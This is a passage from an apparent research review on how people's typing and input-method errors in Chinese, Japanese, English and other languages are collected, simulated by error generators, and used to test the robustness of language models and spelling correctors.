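Random letter edits have no direct counterpart in these languages because the finished text has no letters to edit. The typo generator by Zhao and colleagues covers only alphabet-based scripts. A program could replace whole characters at random, but with 13 characters per pronunciation, the new character would sound the same as the original only about once in 450 tries.

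Edit distance is also misleading for these errors. *Building a Japanese Typo Dataset from Wikipedia's Revision History* (Tanaka, Murawaki and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "harituke", which can become 貼り付け (pasting) or 磔 (crucifixion). A user who picks the wrong one has typed every letter correctly, but the two words share no characters and are four edits apart. In Chinese, too, a wrong choice can change the number of characters, since the letters "tie" can stand for the two characters 提额 ("ti e", raise a credit limit) or the single character 贴 ("tie", to stick).

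### Errors of sound and errors of shape

Some errors also replace a character with one that looks like it. These occur in handwriting, in scanned text when software misreads a printed character, and with shape-based input methods such as Cangjie, where each key stands for part of a character instead of a sound. Someone typing pinyin has fewer chances to make this error, because the editor lists only characters that match the typed sound.

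Liu and colleagues collected incorrect words from five sources and asked two native speakers whether each error involved similar sound, similar shape or both. The table shows the three largest sources and the total.

| Source | Errors | Similar sound | Similar shape | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book by Taiwan's education ministry | 1,333 | 67% | 66% | 37% |
| Handwritten essays, Taipei middle school | 1,645 | 80% | 31% | 21% |
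| Online lists from high schools in China | 621 | 83% | 48% | 35% |
| All five sources | 4,172 | 76% | 46% | 29% |

The overlap is large because many characters contain a part that hints at their pronunciation, and characters that share this part often look and sound alike.

Sound-alike errors made up 80% of the errors in the handwritten essays, so writers evidently confuse characters with the same sound even when they aren't typing by sound. This figure leaves out malformed characters that don't exist, which Liu and colleagues had to skip when they copied the essays into a computer. These are the closest Chinese equivalent of a non-word error, and a keyboard can't produce them.

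Most of these errors come from students or from books about common mistakes. They show which characters people confuse, but not how often adults make such errors when typing messages.

### Learners' essays and native speakers' posts

The usual test sets for Chinese spelling correction have a similar limitation. They come from the SIGHAN competitions of 2013, 2014 and 2015. Wu, Liu and Lee, in *Chinese Spelling Check Evaluation at SIGHAN Bake-off 2013*, describe the first set as students' essays, and the 2014 essays are by people learning Chinese as a foreign language.

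*CSCD-NS* (Hu, Meng and Zhou, 2022) argues that native speakers make different errors because of the software they type with. One SIGHAN essay has 错勿 in place of 错误 ("mistake"). Both are pronounced "cuowu", but 错勿 is not a word. Modern input method editors rank their suggestions with a language model, and Hu and colleagues found no way of typing the word that would make an editor offer 错勿 in that sentence.

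Their own collection uses posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. They split the posts into more than eight million sentences and used an error-detection model to discard the 91.2% that looked correct. At least two native speakers then checked each sentence in a random sample of the rest, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. The annotators dropped sentences that were ambiguous or had more than one reasonable correction.

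| | SIGHAN 2013–2015 | CSCD-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Learners | Native speakers |
| Text | Essays | Weibo posts |
| Sentences | About 9,600 | 40,000 |
| Sentences with an error | 77–86% | 46% |
| Errors that give a valid word of two or more characters | 23.3% on average | 49.4% |

The last row reflects the editor's tendency to suggest real words. A typical error is 不在 ("not at") for 不再 ("no longer"), both typed "buzai". The true share of valid words is higher than 49.4%, because Hu and colleagues never count a single character as a valid word in this tally. For example, they put 因 ("because") for 应 ("should") in the other category, although both are ordinary words.

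More than 97% of the errors in CSCD-NS have the same pinyin as the intended word or differ from it by one letter. Hu and colleagues explain that input methods often use context to correct slightly mistyped pinyin, so larger slips seldom reach the text.

Hu and colleagues collected errors that remained uncorrected in posts already online. Most of the collections described earlier lack such errors. But the detection model was trained partly on the SIGHAN sets, so it may have missed errors unlike those that learners make. The rule about ambiguous sentences also removed some of the errors hardest for a reader or a model to resolve.

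The 46% in the table is not a natural error rate, because the detection model had already removed most correct sentences. When Hu and colleagues checked 2,000 of the discarded sentences, 99.2% were indeed correct. This gives a rough estimate for the original posts:

share of sentences with an error ≈ 0.088 × 0.46 + 0.912 × 0.008 ≈ 0.048

About one sentence in 20 would therefore contain an error. The rate for chatbot prompts may be higher, since at least some of the posts are news items, which people probably check more carefully.

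Programmers make conversion errors too. Hagiwara and Mita show a Chinese sentence from the GitHub corpus about module code being private by default, in which the programmer wrote 时 ("time") instead of 是 ("is"). Both are typed "shi". In a Japanese example about a blog's header and footer, the writer entered 降った ("fell", as rain does) instead of フッタ ("footer"). Both are read "futta".

### People retyping test questions

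Si and colleagues designed READIN to measure how such errors affect a model. As in NoiseQA, people retyped existing test questions, here from four Chinese benchmarks. Three people typed each sentence, each with a different editor (Microsoft, QQ or Sogou), because editors suggest different words in different orders. Participants had to type at least about 40 characters a minute and could not correct anything afterwards. A separate part of the benchmark uses speech recognition instead of typing.

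To find out where the errors came from, Si and colleagues watched recordings of 240 sentences being typed:

| | Typed full pinyin | Typed only initials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters | 29.8% | 14.3% | 44% |
| Right letters, wrong candidate | 39.3% | 16.7% | 56% |

Simulating only pinyin typos would miss more than half of these errors, and simulating only swaps between words that sound the same would miss most of the rest.

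The models lost a lot of accuracy. The first three rows of the table show results for RoBERTa-wwm, and the last two show results for two other models. The final column counts only the worst result among the three typed versions of each question.

| Task | Clean | Retyped, average | Retyped, worst of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing that two questions mean the same | 78.9% | 42.8% | 15.2% |
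| Recognizing that two questions differ | 65.8% | 81.9% | 65.9% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 69.8% | 60.8% | 46.7% |
| Turning questions into database queries | 44.9% | 28.9% | 12.0% |
| Translating into English (BLEU) | 23.2 | 16.4 | 9.4 |

The 36-point loss in the first row is misleading by itself. Si and colleagues explain that the model had learned to treat shared characters as a sign that two questions mean the same. Retyping both questions left them with fewer characters in common, so the model classified more pairs as different, which lowered its score in the first row and raised it in the second. The plain average of the two rows falls by 10 points, from 72.3% to 62.3%.

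These losses were measured on models that predate current chatbots, and on very noisy text. The retyped versions differ from the originals in 17 to 19% of their characters, while only about one Weibo sentence in 20 seems to contain any error. Si and colleagues set the speed limit and banned corrections because participants in a trial run kept checking and fixing what they had typed. Like NoiseQA, READIN therefore includes errors that users would normally fix before sending.

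### Conversion errors in Japanese Wikipedia

Tanaka and colleagues collected Japanese errors from Wikipedia's edit history. They couldn't copy the method Max and Wisniewski had used for French, because Japanese is written without spaces between words. A spell checker works on separate words, and a typo can make software split a sentence in the wrong place.

They therefore compared whole sentences and treated neighbouring changes as one block. For errors in kana or Roman letters, they required an edit distance of one. They counted an edit as the correction of a conversion error if both versions of the changed block contained kanji and software that guesses readings gave the old and new sentences the same reading. For example, one writer had typed 以降 ("after") instead of 移行 ("transition"), both of which are read "ikou".

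This produced 526,694 pairs of sentences, of which 240,219 (46%) were conversion errors. Ten crowdworkers judged each pair in a sample, without knowing which version was older. A majority judged the old version unnatural and the new one natural for 69.8% of the conversion errors, compared with 78 to 89% for the other types. Some of the remaining edits were matters of taste. The most frequent change replaced one word for "production" (製作) with another (制作), both read "seisaku", and the opposite change was the third most frequent.

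The first version of the dataset included only conversion errors in which the reading stayed the same. A later paper in Japanese, *日本語Wikipediaの編集履歴に基づく入力誤りデータセットと訂正システムの改良* (田中, 村脇 and colleagues, 2021), added errors in which the reading was mistyped. In one, the writer typed 龍 ("dragon", read "ryuu") instead of 理由 ("reason", read "riyuu"). The new version has 268,114 conversion errors with the right reading and 28,514 with a slightly wrong one.

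By this count, 90% of the conversion errors on Wikipedia came from choosing the wrong candidate, compared with 56% in READIN. Part of the difference comes from a filter that removed two thirds of the mistyped readings but few of the other errors. Before filtering, the Wikipedia share was 78%. The languages and tasks also differ, but a higher share on Wikipedia makes sense. Mistyped letters often produce something absurd, which a writer is likely to notice and fix before saving, whereas a wrong candidate can look normal.

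The collection also misses many errors. In a separate check, crowdworkers reviewed 11,000 random Wikipedia edits and found 1,127 corrections of typing errors. The method captured 61% of these, and about a quarter of the edits it kept were not corrections.

### Confusion sets and simulated input methods

The easiest way to make artificial errors in Chinese is with a confusion set, which lists, for each character, others that people might confuse with it because they sound or look similar. A program picks a character in a clean text and replaces it with one from that character's list. Researchers often evaluate these sets on learners' errors, as Lee, Wu and colleagues (2019) did with the SIGHAN data in *Building a Confused Character Set for Chinese Spell Checking*.

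A good list of possible wrong characters contains nearly every error that people make. Liu and colleagues' program suggested about 104 characters for each correct one, and these included the actual wrong character in 97% of their 4,100 errors. But a generator that chooses at random from such a list would match the writer's error only about once in a hundred tries.

Programs that use confusion sets also change one character at a time, while people who use an input method editor often get a whole word wrong. One program turned 病毒 ("virus") into 病独, which sounds the same ("bingdu") but is not a word. Someone who types "bingdu" would have trouble getting an editor to suggest it. Si and colleagues showed two judges 160 pairs of sentences, each pairing a retyped sentence with one containing random sound-alike characters. The judges found the retyped sentence more plausible 87.5% of the time.

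Hu and colleagues instead ran Google's input method with mistakes in it. For each error, their program did the following:

1. It chose a word or character in a correct sentence, at rates taken from CSCD-NS.
2. It kept the pinyin, changed it slightly or changed it a lot, again at rates taken from CSCD-NS.
3. It entered the preceding text and the pinyin into the editor.
4. It took the editor's first suggestion, or the second or third if the first was the original word.
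5. It kept the new sentence only if a language model found it less probable than the original.

The last step is necessary because input method editors are good enough that the "wrong" suggestion sometimes produces another correct sentence. This step may also discard realistic errors that happen to read well.

To compare methods, Hu and colleagues applied this program and a confusion set to the same sentences from an existing collection of speech recognition errors. They trained correction models on each kind of artificial error alone and tested them on the real errors in CSCD-NS. The table gives F1 scores.

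| Source of training errors | BERT | Soft-Masked BERT | BART | Baichuan2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion set | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Speech recognition | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Input method | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Input method errors gave the best results with all four models. They also came closest to CSCD-NS in the mix of same-sound and similar-sound errors and in the share of valid words, partly because the program took its error rates from CSCD-NS. Using those rates may also have raised the F1 scores, but it can't easily explain why confusion sets did so much worse than speech recognition, since neither used them.

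On these measures, running an actual input method clearly simulates errors better, but it still leaves out some common habits, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Their program always types full pinyin, but READIN's participants typed only initials in 31% of the cases examined. Many phone users also type on a nine-key pad, where each key stands for several letters.

### Japanese tests of recent models

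Mibayashi and Ohshima's 2026 study simulated both mistyped readings and wrong candidates in Japanese questions. For mistyped readings, their program converted part of a question into Roman letters, swapped or replaced a letter, and converted the result back into kana and kanji. For wrong candidates, it replaced words with others that have the same reading, drawn from a short confusion set. It also imitated typing an English word in Japanese mode ("minecraft" becomes みねcらft) and typing letters or digits in the full-width form used in Japanese text.

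Researchers tested eleven models on 384 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. They altered about 10% of the characters or words that each type of change could affect and left the answer choices unchanged.

| Change to the question | Average accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | – |
| Two letters swapped before conversion | 56.2% | 4.7 points |
| One letter replaced before conversion | 54.2% | 6.7 points |
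| Word with the same reading | 60.5% | 0.4 points |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% | 0.0 points |
| Wide letters and digits | 61.0% | −0.1 points |

Mistyped readings reduced accuracy most on common-sense questions, where the average fell from 84.7% to 73.8% with swapped letters and to 73.0% with replaced ones. The strongest model overall, a version of GPT-OSS-20B with extra Japanese training, lost 5.2 and 6.3 points, respectively, across the three benchmarks. None of the models had more than about 20 billion parameters, so larger chatbots may lose less accuracy.

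Users probably fix the errors that hurt performance most. The program turned 通常 ("normally") into t部う時ょう, which few people would send without noticing. It also chose replacement letters without regard to keyboard layout, and its conversion step, unlike Chinese input method editors, doesn't use context to repair mistyped letters. If the errors Japanese users leave in are mostly wrong conversion candidates, as they seem to be for Wikipedia writers, the 0.4-point gap would be closer to what users experience.

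That gap is doubtful, because the program could replace a word only if it was in the confusion set. On the 128 common-sense questions, six of the eleven models scored the same with and without these replacements, and the other five each got one fewer question right. The program probably changed very few of those questions. When it did change one, the rest of the sentence was sometimes enough for a model to find the answer. In a question about which Nintendo console has an eight-button controller "as of 2024", the program replaced 現在 ("currently") with 原罪 ("original sin"), both read "genzai", and the model still answered correctly.

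## Programs that imitate human errors

Hu and colleagues could imitate Chinese typing errors by running a real input method with mistakes in it. In English or Russian, letters go straight from the keyboard into the text, so a program that imitates errors needs a description of how people mistype. These programs differ mainly in how much of that description comes from data. Some follow a few rules a programmer took from typing research, while others learn from thousands of examples to produce faulty sentences.

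### Rules from typing research

MulTypo, the generator by Zhao and colleagues, covers twelve languages and needs no collection of errors. The user chooses a noise rate, and the program multiplies it by the number of words to get the number of typos. For each typo, it does the following:

1. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. The square roots of 4 and 9 are 2 and 3, so if a text had only two words, one of four letters and one of nine, their chances would be 40% and 60%. The program skips one-letter words and numbers, including number words.
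2. It picks an edit operation. Insertion has a 15.25% chance, and deletion, substitution and transposition have 28.25% each.
3. It picks a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with the weights rising evenly in between.
4. It makes the edit. New letters come from the keys immediately to the left or right in the same row. It swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them.
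5. It checks that the edit has changed the word and hasn't reversed an earlier edit. It then halves the word's weight, so that the next typo is more likely to fall elsewhere.

At a noise rate of 20%, the five-word sentence "The train leaves at seven" gets one typo. "Seven" is a number, so the program doesn't change it. The chance of getting the typo is 31% for "leaves", 29% for "train", 22% for "the" and 18% for "at". If the program picks "train", it never changes the "t" and has a one-in-three chance of changing the "n". If it substitutes another letter for the "n", the result is "traib" or "traim", each with an overall chance of a little more than 1%.

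MulTypo can produce the well-known misspelling "recieve", because different hands type the "e" and the "i", but not "apparant", because "a" and "e" are in different rows. For the same reason, it never replaces "s" with "w" or "x", although both keys are next to it. Zhao and colleagues base the same-row rule on a 1964 finding that sideways slips are more common than others, but that finding doesn't justify excluding the others completely.

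MulTypo's position weights suit raw typing better than finished text. The program changes the last letter of a word more often than any other, but Baba and Suzuki found that the errors in common misspellings tend to be in the middle of the word. MulTypo also has no rules based on sound, so it produces phonetic misspellings only by accident. Zhao and colleagues designed it for physical keyboards and leave touchscreens to later work.

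### Probabilities counted from real errors

The idea of estimating error probabilities from text comes from spelling correction. Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*, assumed that writers know which word they want but that something distorts it on the way to the page. Given a typed word *t*, their program looks for the correction *c* with the highest value of:

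Pr(c) × Pr(t | c)

Pr(c) is the probability of the word itself, estimated from how often it occurs in news agency text. Pr(t | c) is the probability that someone who means *c* will type *t*. For the typo "acress", the main candidates were:

| Correction | Occurrences in 44 million words | Probability of typing "acress" instead | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| acres | 2,879 | 417 in 13 million, plus 205 in 6 million | 45% |
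| actress | 1,343 | 55 in 470,000 | 37% |
| across | 8,436 | 93 in 10 million | 18% |

"Acres" has two entries because either "s" at the end of "acress" could be the extra one. The program ranked "acres" first, but the sentence was about a "stellar and versatile acress", so the writer almost certainly meant "actress".

To draw a misspelling of a correct word c, an error generator needs only Pr(t | c), the probability of typing t when c is intended. Kernighan and colleagues estimated these probabilities from four tables of counts, one for each edit operation. For insertions and deletions, the counts also depend on the preceding letter. For example, the tables include 427 cases of a missing "i" after a "t", as in "negotations".

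Because Kernighan and colleagues had no list of real corrections to count, their program counted its own. It began by treating all edits as equally likely, corrected the misspellings in a year of news text, counted the edits it had used, and repeated the process with the new counts. The resulting tables of counts therefore cover only non-word errors one edit from a dictionary word, and a generator that used them would produce only errors of that kind.

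The counts contain useful information about errors. For 332 typos with two possible corrections, the program agreed with the majority of three human judges 87% of the time. When it ignored the error probabilities and chose the more common word, it agreed 77% of the time.

Brill and Moore (2000), in *An Improved Error Model for Noisy Channel Spelling Correction*, replaced single-letter edits with edits to groups of letters. Their model can produce "fisikle" from "physical", which is six single-letter edits away, by changing "ph" to "f", "y" to "i", "c" to "k" and "al" to "le". It also accounts for whether an edit comes at the start, middle or end of a word, since people often write "reluctent" for "reluctant" but rarely "entler" for "antler".

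Brill and Moore trained the model on 80% of a list of 10,000 common misspellings and tested it on the rest. It ranked the right correction first for 95.0% of those misspellings, compared with 89.5% for a model much like that of Kernighan and colleagues. Modeling groups of letters therefore accounts for some spelling errors that single edits miss, especially those based on sound, though the test did not measure how well the model generates errors.

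### Counts from search logs and corrected essays

Search logs contain far more errors than lists of misspellings do. *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings* (2019) describes an error generator built from searches that people corrected themselves. It estimates the probability of each wrong letter from up to three letters before it, so it can learn that a mistake is common after "rec" but rare elsewhere.

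Kuznetsov and Urdiales (2021), in *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*, used 94 million searches made in the business software of their employer, HubSpot. They looked for similar queries that the same user had typed close together, and kept the 195,000 pairs in which the queries were one edit apart and the presumed correct one was at least 15 times as popular as the other. Their generator uses three statistics from these pairs: the share of each edit operation, the letters that people type in place of each letter, and how far along the query the error falls.

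Many of these errors are more relevant to chatbots than those in keystroke logs, because users corrected them only after submitting the query. But the filters distort the counts. To exclude unfinished queries such as "jess" for "jessica", Kuznetsov and Urdiales dropped every pair in which the supposed typo was the beginning of the correct query. This also removed typos in which only the last letter was missing. Another filter removed queries with an extra letter at the beginning or end.

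Martynov, Baushenko and colleagues (2023), in *A Methodology for Generative Spelling Correction via Natural Spelling Errors Emulation*, imitated the errors in a particular collection of text. Their program compares each faulty sentence with its corrected version and records the type and position of every error. It then adds errors with the same distribution to clean sentences. They used it for Russian social media posts and for English.

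The noise model by Náplava and colleagues, called KaziText, covers grammar as well as spelling. It divides errors into eight classes:

| Class | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diacritics | Removes accents | café → cafe |
| Casing | Changes capital or small letters | Monday → monday |
| Spelling | Edits letters, or substitutes a similar word | wrong → worng, break → brake |
| Prefixes and suffixes | Replaces the beginning or end of a word | do → doing |
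| Punctuation | Adds, removes or replaces marks | However, → However |
| Spacing | Adds or removes spaces | without → with out |
| Word order | Moves neighbouring words | is it → it is |
| Other common errors | Replaces phrases as in the corrected texts | a lot of → many |

The profiles of writers described earlier consist of the counts for each class, taken from corrected texts. Náplava and colleagues avoided hand-written rules for particular languages, so anyone with corrected texts in another language can make a new profile. Users can turn classes off, for example to keep only spelling and spacing when studying typing errors. Each profile has separate versions for training and testing, so that a model is not trained and tested on noise estimated from the same texts.

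The profile for native English writers is based on only 988 sentences, while the three collections by learners of English contain between 33,000 and 57,000 sentences each. Rare errors by native writers will hardly appear in so small a sample, which limits how accurate the profile can be.

A program that uses counts of real errors may still leave important choices to the programmer. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) takes the proportions of several grammar errors from learners' writing, but its spelling errors are equally likely to be non-words or similar real words suggested by Aspell, a free spell checker. In the typed exam essays that Flor and colleagues studied, 18% of spelling errors were real words.

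### Networks trained to write errors

Counting methods usually treat each error separately, but some mistakes depend on the rest of the sentence. *Artificial Error Generation with Machine Translation and Syntactic Patterns* (2017) proposed generating errors by translating correct English into incorrect English. The training data are the same pairs of faulty and corrected sentences used to train grammar correctors, with the input and output swapped.

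Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel (2018), in *Wronging a Right*, imitated human errors with a neural network trained on exam texts by learners of English. It produced sentences such as "She promissed to turn over a new leaf". Spelling accounted for 11% of the errors in the exam texts but only 1 to 4% of those in the network's output, depending on how its words were chosen. Kasewa and colleagues explain that the network could reproduce only misspellings from its training data, and the words misspelled there seldom occurred in the new text.

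Later work tried other kinds of network, and *The Unbearable Weight of Generating Artificial Errors for Grammatical Error Correction* (2019) compared several. Networks trained from scratch need a lot of corrected text. In *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too*, Luhtaru, Purason and colleagues (2024) cite earlier systems that used from half a million to more than a million examples. They started from versions of Llama 2, an open language model, that already had extra training in Estonian, Ukrainian or German, so they could use only about 9,000 corrected sentences for Estonian, 19,000 for German and 31,000 for Ukrainian.

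Luhtaru and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to add mistakes to correct sentences. They first gave it two examples and asked for grammar and spelling mistakes in general, but the results lacked some kinds of error. They then named the missing kinds in the prompt, added two more examples and raised the setting that makes the model's output more varied. The mix of errors a prompted model produces therefore depends partly on which kinds the researcher thinks to request.

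A model that rewrites whole sentences can also change more than the spelling. Luhtaru and colleagues had annotators examine the generated Estonian sentences, and added labels for invented content, swapped synonyms and words altered beyond recognition. A corrector can tolerate a few such cases in its training data. In a question-answering test, however, these changes may alter the correct answer, so the tester would have to check for them.

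### A simulated typist

*Typoist* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a person typing a given phrase on a phone. One part of the program moves a finger, another moves the eyes between the keys and the text, and a third keeps an uncertain memory of what is already on the screen. A controller decides where to look, which key to press next and whether to go back and fix something. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards for finishing quickly with few errors.

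Errors arise in several ways. The faster the finger moves, the less accurately it lands, so it may hit a neighbouring key or miss the keys altogether. Speed also makes the program more likely to tap a key twice or press two keys in the wrong order. It can forget a letter too, and the probability grows with the time *t* since it last checked the text:

chance of forgetting the next letter = 1 − e^(−kt)

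The constant *k* depends on the typist. If it were 0.01 per second, the chance would be 2% after two seconds without checking and 9.5% after ten. The program can also miss a typo when it checks the text, though less often if it checks for longer. In one simulation of the phrase "welcome to chi", it left out the "l" and typed "e" for "w", corrected both, and then submitted the phrase with an extra "i" that it hadn't detected.

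Unlike the other designs, this one lets a user separately vary the simulated person's speed, attention and willingness to correct, which together determine the errors that survive. However, the program always works from the correct spelling. Shi and colleagues use "mistakes" to mean misreadings of the screen or the finger's position, so their program does not simulate a person who writes "visable" believing it is right.

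The simulated autocorrect isn't realistic either. When the user presses the space bar, it repairs any word within two edits of the intended one, so it never inserts a wrong word as a real phone sometimes does. It cut the rate of surviving errors from 5.6% of keystrokes to 2.3%. In the human data that *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* uses for comparison, typists with and without autocorrect left errors at nearly the same rate, about 3.4%. This human comparison is rough because the autocorrect group typed only 148 sentences.

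### Asking people whether errors look natural

To test whether MulTypo's errors look realistic to people, Zhao and colleagues recruited at least 15 participants in each of twelve languages. Each participant saw 30 sentences, half with errors from MulTypo and half with errors from a baseline program that used the same four operations but ignored the keyboard layout. Participants marked the typos in each sentence as natural or unnatural.

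| Language | MulTypo sentences judged natural, of 15 | Baseline sentences judged natural, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Armenian | 10.20 | 4.87 |
| English | 10.00 | 4.79 |
| Russian | 9.67 | 7.67 |
| Hindi | 9.40 | 6.67 |
| German | 8.93 | 5.27 |
| Tamil | 6.13 | 5.07 |
| Arabic | 6.00 | 6.60 |

MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic, where the small difference in favour of the baseline could easily be due to chance. But the instructions probably influenced the result. They defined natural typos as mistakes people might realistically make on a physical keyboard, and gave errors "influenced by the keyboard layout or adjacent keys" as an example. Unlike the baseline, MulTypo is designed to produce such errors, so a participant could have favoured it just by checking whether each wrong letter was next to the correct one on the keyboard.

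The study also didn't include any sentences with recorded human errors, so it's unclear whether 10 out of 15 is a good score. If participants had judged 10 of 15 sentences with human errors natural, MulTypo would have matched human typing on this measure, but if they had judged 14 natural, it would have fallen well short. Si and colleagues' comparison for Chinese, described earlier, did include human errors, and the judges usually preferred them to random sound-alike characters.

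Two thirds of the sentences had noise rates of 40 or 70%, which hardly anyone reaches in ordinary writing. Participants found such sentences less natural whichever program had made them, so the averages in the table probably understate how natural MulTypo's errors look at 10%. For some languages, many participants were also non-native speakers with only basic skills, including nine of the 15 for Georgian and eight of the 15 each for Armenian and Bengali.

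Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge. It also preferred MulTypo, though the difference for Arabic was again not significant. This result adds little evidence, because the model received the same instructions.

Kasewa and colleagues made three sets of sentences, one for each way of choosing the network's words. Each set mixed 50 real sentences with 50 generated ones, and they asked one evaluator to pick out the generated ones. The evaluator's best F1 was 0.39, which they take as a sign that most of the generated sentences could pass for human.

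That conclusion is too strong. The evaluator was asked to mark only sentences that seemed artificial with high confidence, which would leave many others unmarked. Marking all 100 sentences as artificial would have given an F1 score of 0.67 without telling any of them apart. The sentences the evaluator marked are more informative. In the set with the best F1, 13 of the 16 marked sentences were artificial, so the network was making some recognizable mistakes. In another set, 7 of the 14 were artificial, which is no better than guessing.

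### Comparing error statistics

A second kind of check compares the generated errors with recorded ones by type. The table shows each operation's share of all letter errors. The phone typists used Google's Gboard keyboard without autocorrect or other aids.

| Errors | Extra letter | Missing letter | Wrong letter | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, search queries (Kuznetsov and Urdiales) | 33% | 18% | 39% | 11% |
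| People, surviving errors on phones (Shi and colleagues) | 26% | 25% | 47% | 2% |
| MulTypo | 15% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Typoist, imitating the same phone typists | under 1% | 1% | 99% | under 1% |

MulTypo swaps letters at least two and a half times as often as the people in either group. Zhao and colleagues based its share of each error type on Baba and Suzuki's finding that insertions are less common than other errors, but in the search data insertions are more common than either deletions or transpositions. In one of the experiments by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, letter swaps did much less damage than keyboard noise, so a generator that swaps letters too often may make a model look more robust than it is.

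Shi and colleagues report that Typoist's results for the phone typists came within one standard deviation of the human average on every error measure except wrong letters. This is a weak test because people vary so much. The typists left out 0.94% of letters on average, with a standard deviation of 1.97, so a program that never left out a letter would also pass on that measure.

Typoist matched people better when the people couldn't correct their typing. A group of adults aged 67 to 89 omitted 10.8% of letters, compared with 10.1% in the simulation, and both omitted letters more often than they hit wrong keys. For people with Parkinson's disease, the rates of wrong letters were also close (12.4% and 12.9%), but the simulation produced fewer than half as many extra letters. Shi and colleagues had adjusted the program's settings for each group before these comparisons, so some agreement was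 expected.

Any program that draws its operations in the proportions found in a collection of human errors will match those proportions, whether or not the individual errors are plausible. It could make the right share of deletions and still remove the wrong letters. A better test than comparing these proportions would use statistics that the programmer hadn't built in, from writers whose errors hadn't gone into the program.

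### Training a spelling corrector

Many researchers judge a generator by training a corrector on its errors and testing the corrector on real ones. *NeuSpell* (2020), a spelling correction toolkit, trains correctors on several kinds of synthetic noise and tests them on real errors. If one generator's errors produce a better corrector than another's, they are presumably more like human errors.

In the best-controlled comparison, Kuznetsov and Urdiales added errors to the same texts with their realistic generator and with a uniform one, then trained identical networks on the two versions. The table shows how often each network restored the correct spelling.

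| Misspellings in the test | Trained on realistic errors | Trained on uniform errors |
|---|---|---|
| HubSpot searches | 56.8% | 43.7% |
| Wikipedia list | 65.9% | 63.6% |
| Aspell list | 40.3% | 37.7% |
| Birkbeck collection | 33.3% | 29.3% |

The gain of 13 points on HubSpot searches is partly circular, because the realistic generator's statistics came from those same misspellings. The gains of 2 to 4 points on the other collections are better evidence of how well it imitates human errors in general. However, networks trained on realistic errors changed correct text slightly more often in every test.

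Kuznetsov and Urdiales also adapted the generator to Russian, Arabic, Greek and Setswana by moving its letter statistics to the corresponding keys. The correctors restored 83 to 94% of the test items. But the generator produced both the training and test errors, so these scores don't show whether the adapted errors resemble those of Russian or Greek typists.

Luhtaru and colleagues compared their fine-tuned Llama generator with a program that makes random edits and inserts spell-checker suggestions. They trained correctors on one million sentences of artificial errors and then on human errors. They scored the correctors with F0.5, which is like F1 but counts wrong corrections more heavily than missed errors.

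| Training data | Estonian | Ukrainian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human errors only | 0.675 | 0.721 | 0.743 |
| Random edits, then human errors | 0.681 | 0.729 | 0.759 |
| Llama's errors, then human errors | 0.700 | 0.741 | 0.768 |

Correctors trained on the learned errors scored higher in all three languages, though by less than 0.02. The second round of training, on human errors, may have hidden part of the difference, since it lets every corrector learn the real patterns. The scores also combine grammar and spelling, and random letter edits can't teach a corrector much about grammar. The higher scores therefore don't show that Llama's misspellings are more human than random ones.

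Synthetic errors can also be useful for training when they are much more frequent than real ones. Martynov and colleagues took error statistics from Russian social media posts and multiplied the number of errors per sentence by ten before applying them to clean text, to give the corrector more to learn from. When one corrector was trained on this text first, its F1 on real posts rose from 0.53 to 0.77. A test with that much noise would be a poor measure of how a model handles ordinary users' writing.

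## Side-by-side tests of the damage done by simulated and recorded errors

In a test, whether simulated errors affect a model the way real ones do matters more than whether they look human. The most direct way to check is to make two copies of a text, add recorded errors to one and simulated errors to the other, and give both to the same model. Few researchers have done this, and their two copies have usually differed in other ways besides the source of the errors.

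### Natural and keyboard errors in French

Belinkov and Bisk made the best-known early comparison, using translation programs. Their French model built each word's representation from its letters. They trained it on about 235,000 clean sentences from TED talks, paired with English translations. They then corrupted a test set of about 800 sentences in five ways and scored the translations.

| Noise in the French text | Words affected | BLEU |
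|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.54 |
| Recorded misspellings from the error dictionary | 41% | 17.42 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | Words of four or more letters | 10.52 |
| Letters scrambled, except the first and last | Words of four or more letters | 9.71 |
| One letter replaced by a neighbouring key | All | 8.26 |
| All letters scrambled | All | 1.71 |

In French, natural errors lowered the model's score by 25.1 points and keyboard errors lowered it by 34.3. Natural errors were also less harmful in German and Czech. These results don't show that models handle human mistakes better, because the keyboard program changed every word, while the error dictionary covered only 41% of the French words.

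A simple correction for this difference reverses the result. If the drop in score were proportional to the number of corrupted words, keyboard errors in 41% of the words would lower the score by 0.41 × 34.3, or about 14 points, much less than the 25-point drop from natural errors.

That correction is too simple, because the first errors in a text probably do more damage than later ones. BLEU counts matching sequences of up to four words. If errors fall at random on 41% of the words in the French text, only 12% (0.59⁴) of its four-word sequences contain no error, so further errors have few intact sequences left to damage. Keyboard noise at 41% could therefore have lowered the score by anything from 14 to almost 34 points. Natural errors lowered it by 25 points, which is within this range, so the experiment doesn't show which kind is worse.

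Many of the French natural errors are wrong accents, homophones or verb endings. Some of these are real words that appear in the model's training data, whereas a simulated keyboard error nearly always produces a string that does not. Real-word errors are harder to repair, though. When Belinkov and Bisk put the French text with natural errors through Google Translate, its score fell from 43.3 to 16.7. Accepting the first suggestion of Google's spell checker for every detected mistake raised it only to 21.4.

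### Matching the amount of noise

A fair comparison needs the same amount of noise in both versions, which neither Belinkov and Bisk's test nor NoiseQA had.

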